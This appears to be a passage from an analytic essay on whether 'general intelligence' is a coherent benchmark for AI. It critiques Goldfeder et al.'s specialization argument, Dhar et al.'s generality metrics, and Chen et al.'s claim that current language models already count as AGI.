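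LeCun and three co-authors later replied to Hassabis along similar lines in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, limited time, memory and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is in their view good at chess only by human standards.

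The fraction is certainly tiny, but it is weaker evidence that human intelligence is specialised than it seems. For example, a panel of ten switches that control a lamp has 1,024 possible settings. A rule specifies whether the lamp is on for each setting, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern for anyone to find, and the only way to learn one is to memorise the whole table. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, similarly argued that people are far from general because they would be hopeless at predicting what a random, complicated program will do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict that.

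Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists, because a system with limited resources does better if it uses them all on one thing. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was a breakthrough, and they doubt that a machine that also had to fold laundry would predict them as well. The 2014 post illustrates the idea with a model in which a mind has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. A generalist with 10 in each has a power of 1,000, while a specialist with 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500, so the specialist is the better choice if both take the same resources to build.

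The answer depends on whether that condition holds, and people are evidence that it doesn't. A commenter on the post pointed out that humans have become chemical engineers, programmers and much else, although evolution never produced a creature specialised in any of these jobs. Starting with a broad capacity to learn and specialising later seems to have worked very well. Goldfeder and colleagues don't dispute that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, but they object to calling this range general.

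Their own goal for AI is a system that can adapt to outperform people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure how fast it learns instead of testing its skills one by one. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, except that they reject his use of people as the benchmark. But they leave open what makes a task useful. Anyone scoring such a system would have to decide which tasks to count and how much weight to give each, a choice that Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider arbitrary.

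Neither LeCun nor Hassabis thinks today's AI is close to human level. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos that January, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, while LeCun said that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun has long argued that such models can't reach the level of a cat. He can say this while denying that there is any general intelligence to rank, because he can compare AI with cats ability by ability. Robots still can't do many of the physical things that any cat can.

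### Measuring breadth without intelligence

If researchers can't agree on what intelligence is, they could measure how widely a system performs well and leave intelligence out of it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose this. They identify three assumptions in current testing. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well at many tasks, stability that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and realism that success comes from an underlying property called intelligence. They think evaluators need only the first. They define a model's generality as its average performance,

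$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

where $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ describes how likely each task is to come up.

The formula has no term for intelligence, but $Q$ is a set of weights on tasks. Suppose a model scores 0.9 at translation, 0.5 at programming and 0.1 at reading charts. If the three tasks are equally common, its generality is 0.5. If 80% of the tasks are translation, 10% are programming and 10% are reading charts, it is 0.78. A translation agency can work out its own $Q$ from its records, but choosing $Q$ for intelligence in general is the same problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

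Dhar and colleagues also say that an average isn't enough, because one model may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. They therefore propose a second measure. If $\psi(h)$ is the model's success rate at difficulty $h$, and $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at, the spread $S$ is given by

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar h)^2\, \psi(h)\, dh$$

and generality is $1/S$. This formula has a strange consequence. Suppose model A can do everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while model B can do everything up to difficulty 4. For a model that stops at difficulty $H$, the integral comes to $H^3/12$, so A has a generality of about 3.5 and B only 0.43. B can do everything that A can do and much more, but the formula makes it an eighth as general. A measure of how gradually success falls off as tasks get harder would avoid this, since both models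 stop abruptly.

Dhar and colleagues are right that testing more tasks gives a more reliable estimate of a model's average. But they assume in their proof that extra questions on the same task help as much as extra tasks. An evaluator who asks a million questions about each of ten tasks will know the model's performance on those ten very precisely, but may still be badly wrong about its performance on other tasks.

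In their thought experiment against the other two assumptions, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains her robot on all three sports, and it learns to play them all. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and his robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a single "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands.

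The example doesn't prove much, because the first robot had practised polo and the second hadn't. A fairer test would be a sport that neither had practised. The third engineer's failure is also an assumption of the story. Comparisons between human athletes suggest that a shared factor is at least possible. One commenter on the 2014 post observed that a 500-pound person will lose to a 150-pound person at tennis, basketball and running, and that a bad leg is a handicap in almost any sport. Others replied that Olympic athletes in different sports have very different bodies and that the heavier person might win at wrestling. General fitness may explain much of the difference in athletic ability among ordinary people but much less of it among champions, because they are all very fit.

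Dhar and colleagues' definition of realism also has a problem. They describe the underlying property as a list of $k$ numbers that determines how well a model does on every task. If $k$ can be as large as you like, such a list always exists, because the numbers inside a neural network determine everything it does. The interesting question is whether a few numbers are enough to predict results on many tasks, and only data can answer it.

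Dhar and colleagues present limited data of their own. One chart shows that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles follow a different trend from their scores on LMArena, which measures which models people prefer. Another shows results on question answering, extracting information from text and programming. They conclude that intelligence tests are poor predictors of useful performance, but the main text gives no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to tell how poor. People may also prefer a model for its style, which we wouldn't expect a puzzle test to predict. Other researchers have found that scores on quite different AI benchmarks usually correlate well. Dhar and colleagues have a good reply, which is that overlapping demands could produce the correlations without any single underlying capacity, as in Thomson's model.

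### Comparisons that survive arbitrary weights

Some comparisons are clear even without a single scale. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and tied on memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. Any set of positive weights therefore puts GPT-5 ahead, though the size of its lead depends on the weights. The lead is 30 points with equal weights, but close to zero if nearly all the weight is on the three tied abilities. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the number is arbitrary, but the order of these two models isn't, at least for the abilities on this list.

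When each side is better at something, the evaluator can ask how extreme the weights would have to be to change the result. Suppose an adult scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics and 9 in memory storage, where GPT-5 scored 10 and 0. If mathematics has weight $w$ and memory storage has the rest, GPT-5 comes out ahead when

$$10w > 6w + 9(1 - w)$$

which means that $w$ must be more than 9/13, or about 69%. People who disagree about whether mathematics deserves 30% or 60% of the weight can still agree that the adult is ahead on these two abilities. With ten abilities and large gaps in both directions, though, reasonable weights will often give opposite results.

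The purpose of a comparison can also narrow the choice of weights. If the question is whether AI can replace human workers, human tasks are the obvious standard, and an evaluator could weight each task by the hours people spend on it or the wages they earn for it. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI by reference to work, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues object that this definition isn't truly general and that the set of tasks keeps growing. The first objection matters little to someone who wants to know about jobs, and evaluators can partly address the second by regularly sampling new tasks.

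Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept all this, because they say general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. But a score that uses wages as weights measures economic value rather than intelligence. If AI made translation almost free, translation would earn a smaller share of all wages, and a system that was good at it would get a lower score even though the system hadn't changed.

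### The claim that AGI already exists

Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that today's language models have general intelligence, agree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel that there is no exact threshold for it. According to Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues say any threshold would be arbitrary but we can recognise clear cases without one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude instead that general intelligence isn't something a system simply has or lacks.

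Many words are useful without exact boundaries. Nobody knows the height at which a person becomes tall, but a seven-foot basketball player is clearly tall. Height has only one dimension, so anyone taller than a clear case is also a clear case. General intelligence has many dimensions, so clear cases help less in judging a system the more it differs from them. People clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it, but a system that wins olympiad medals and can't remember what happened yesterday isn't much like either.

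Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. They say it is coherent to hold that nobody does, but set that view aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. Easwaran identifies this as the important step in their argument. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post written in reply, also finds the main problem in the question they ask, and objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Schneider says many beings have general intelligence in a loose sense, because they combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations. AGI is a stricter standard that requires a system to match a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. Broad success is good evidence of general intelligence in the loose sense, but it doesn't settle whether a system has reached AGI.

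Chen and colleagues argue that the models' weaknesses don't matter for general intelligence. Models don't set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers correctly whenever someone asks. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess player who took ten years to reach master strength is as good as one who took a year. Models make things up, but people have false memories.

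Critics at Daily Nous found these replies too hasty. Will Conner finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations, and says that the comparison with an oracle needs much more argument. Elisa Freschi replies to the point about chess that a child who learns from so little data must be recognising patterns, while a model depends on the quantity of data. The chess example also leaves out changes to the game. If the rules changed next month, the player who learned in one year would probably adapt sooner. On false statements, another commenter says that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are completely unpredictable. That is overstated, since Zhou and colleagues predicted fairly well which questions a model would get wrong, but they used a separate program, and a user usually has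 only the model's answer.

Tim Maudlin objects to Chen and colleagues' method of judging machines by their behaviour, as we judge other people. In an ordinary grocery, he says, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if you knew that many people had worked hard to make objects that only look like fruit. He argues that what we know about how a machine came to exist should likewise affect what we conclude from its behaviour.

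A reader can accept part of this argument without sharing Maudlin's view that language models are unintelligent. When a student passes a physics exam, we assume she can also find her way home and remember the exam tomorrow, because people who can do physics can nearly always do these things. An evaluator has to check each of these abilities in a machine. This difference also answers Chen and colleagues' complaint that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for AI. We can infer a lot from a little evidence about a person because we already know so much about people.

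It may also explain why the standard for AGI keeps moving. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. He now says they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat such shifts as a sign that "human-level intelligence" is a poor standard. A less damning explanation is that when only people could write programs and prove theorems, anyone who could do these things could also learn from experience, so nobody needed to make learning a separate requirement.
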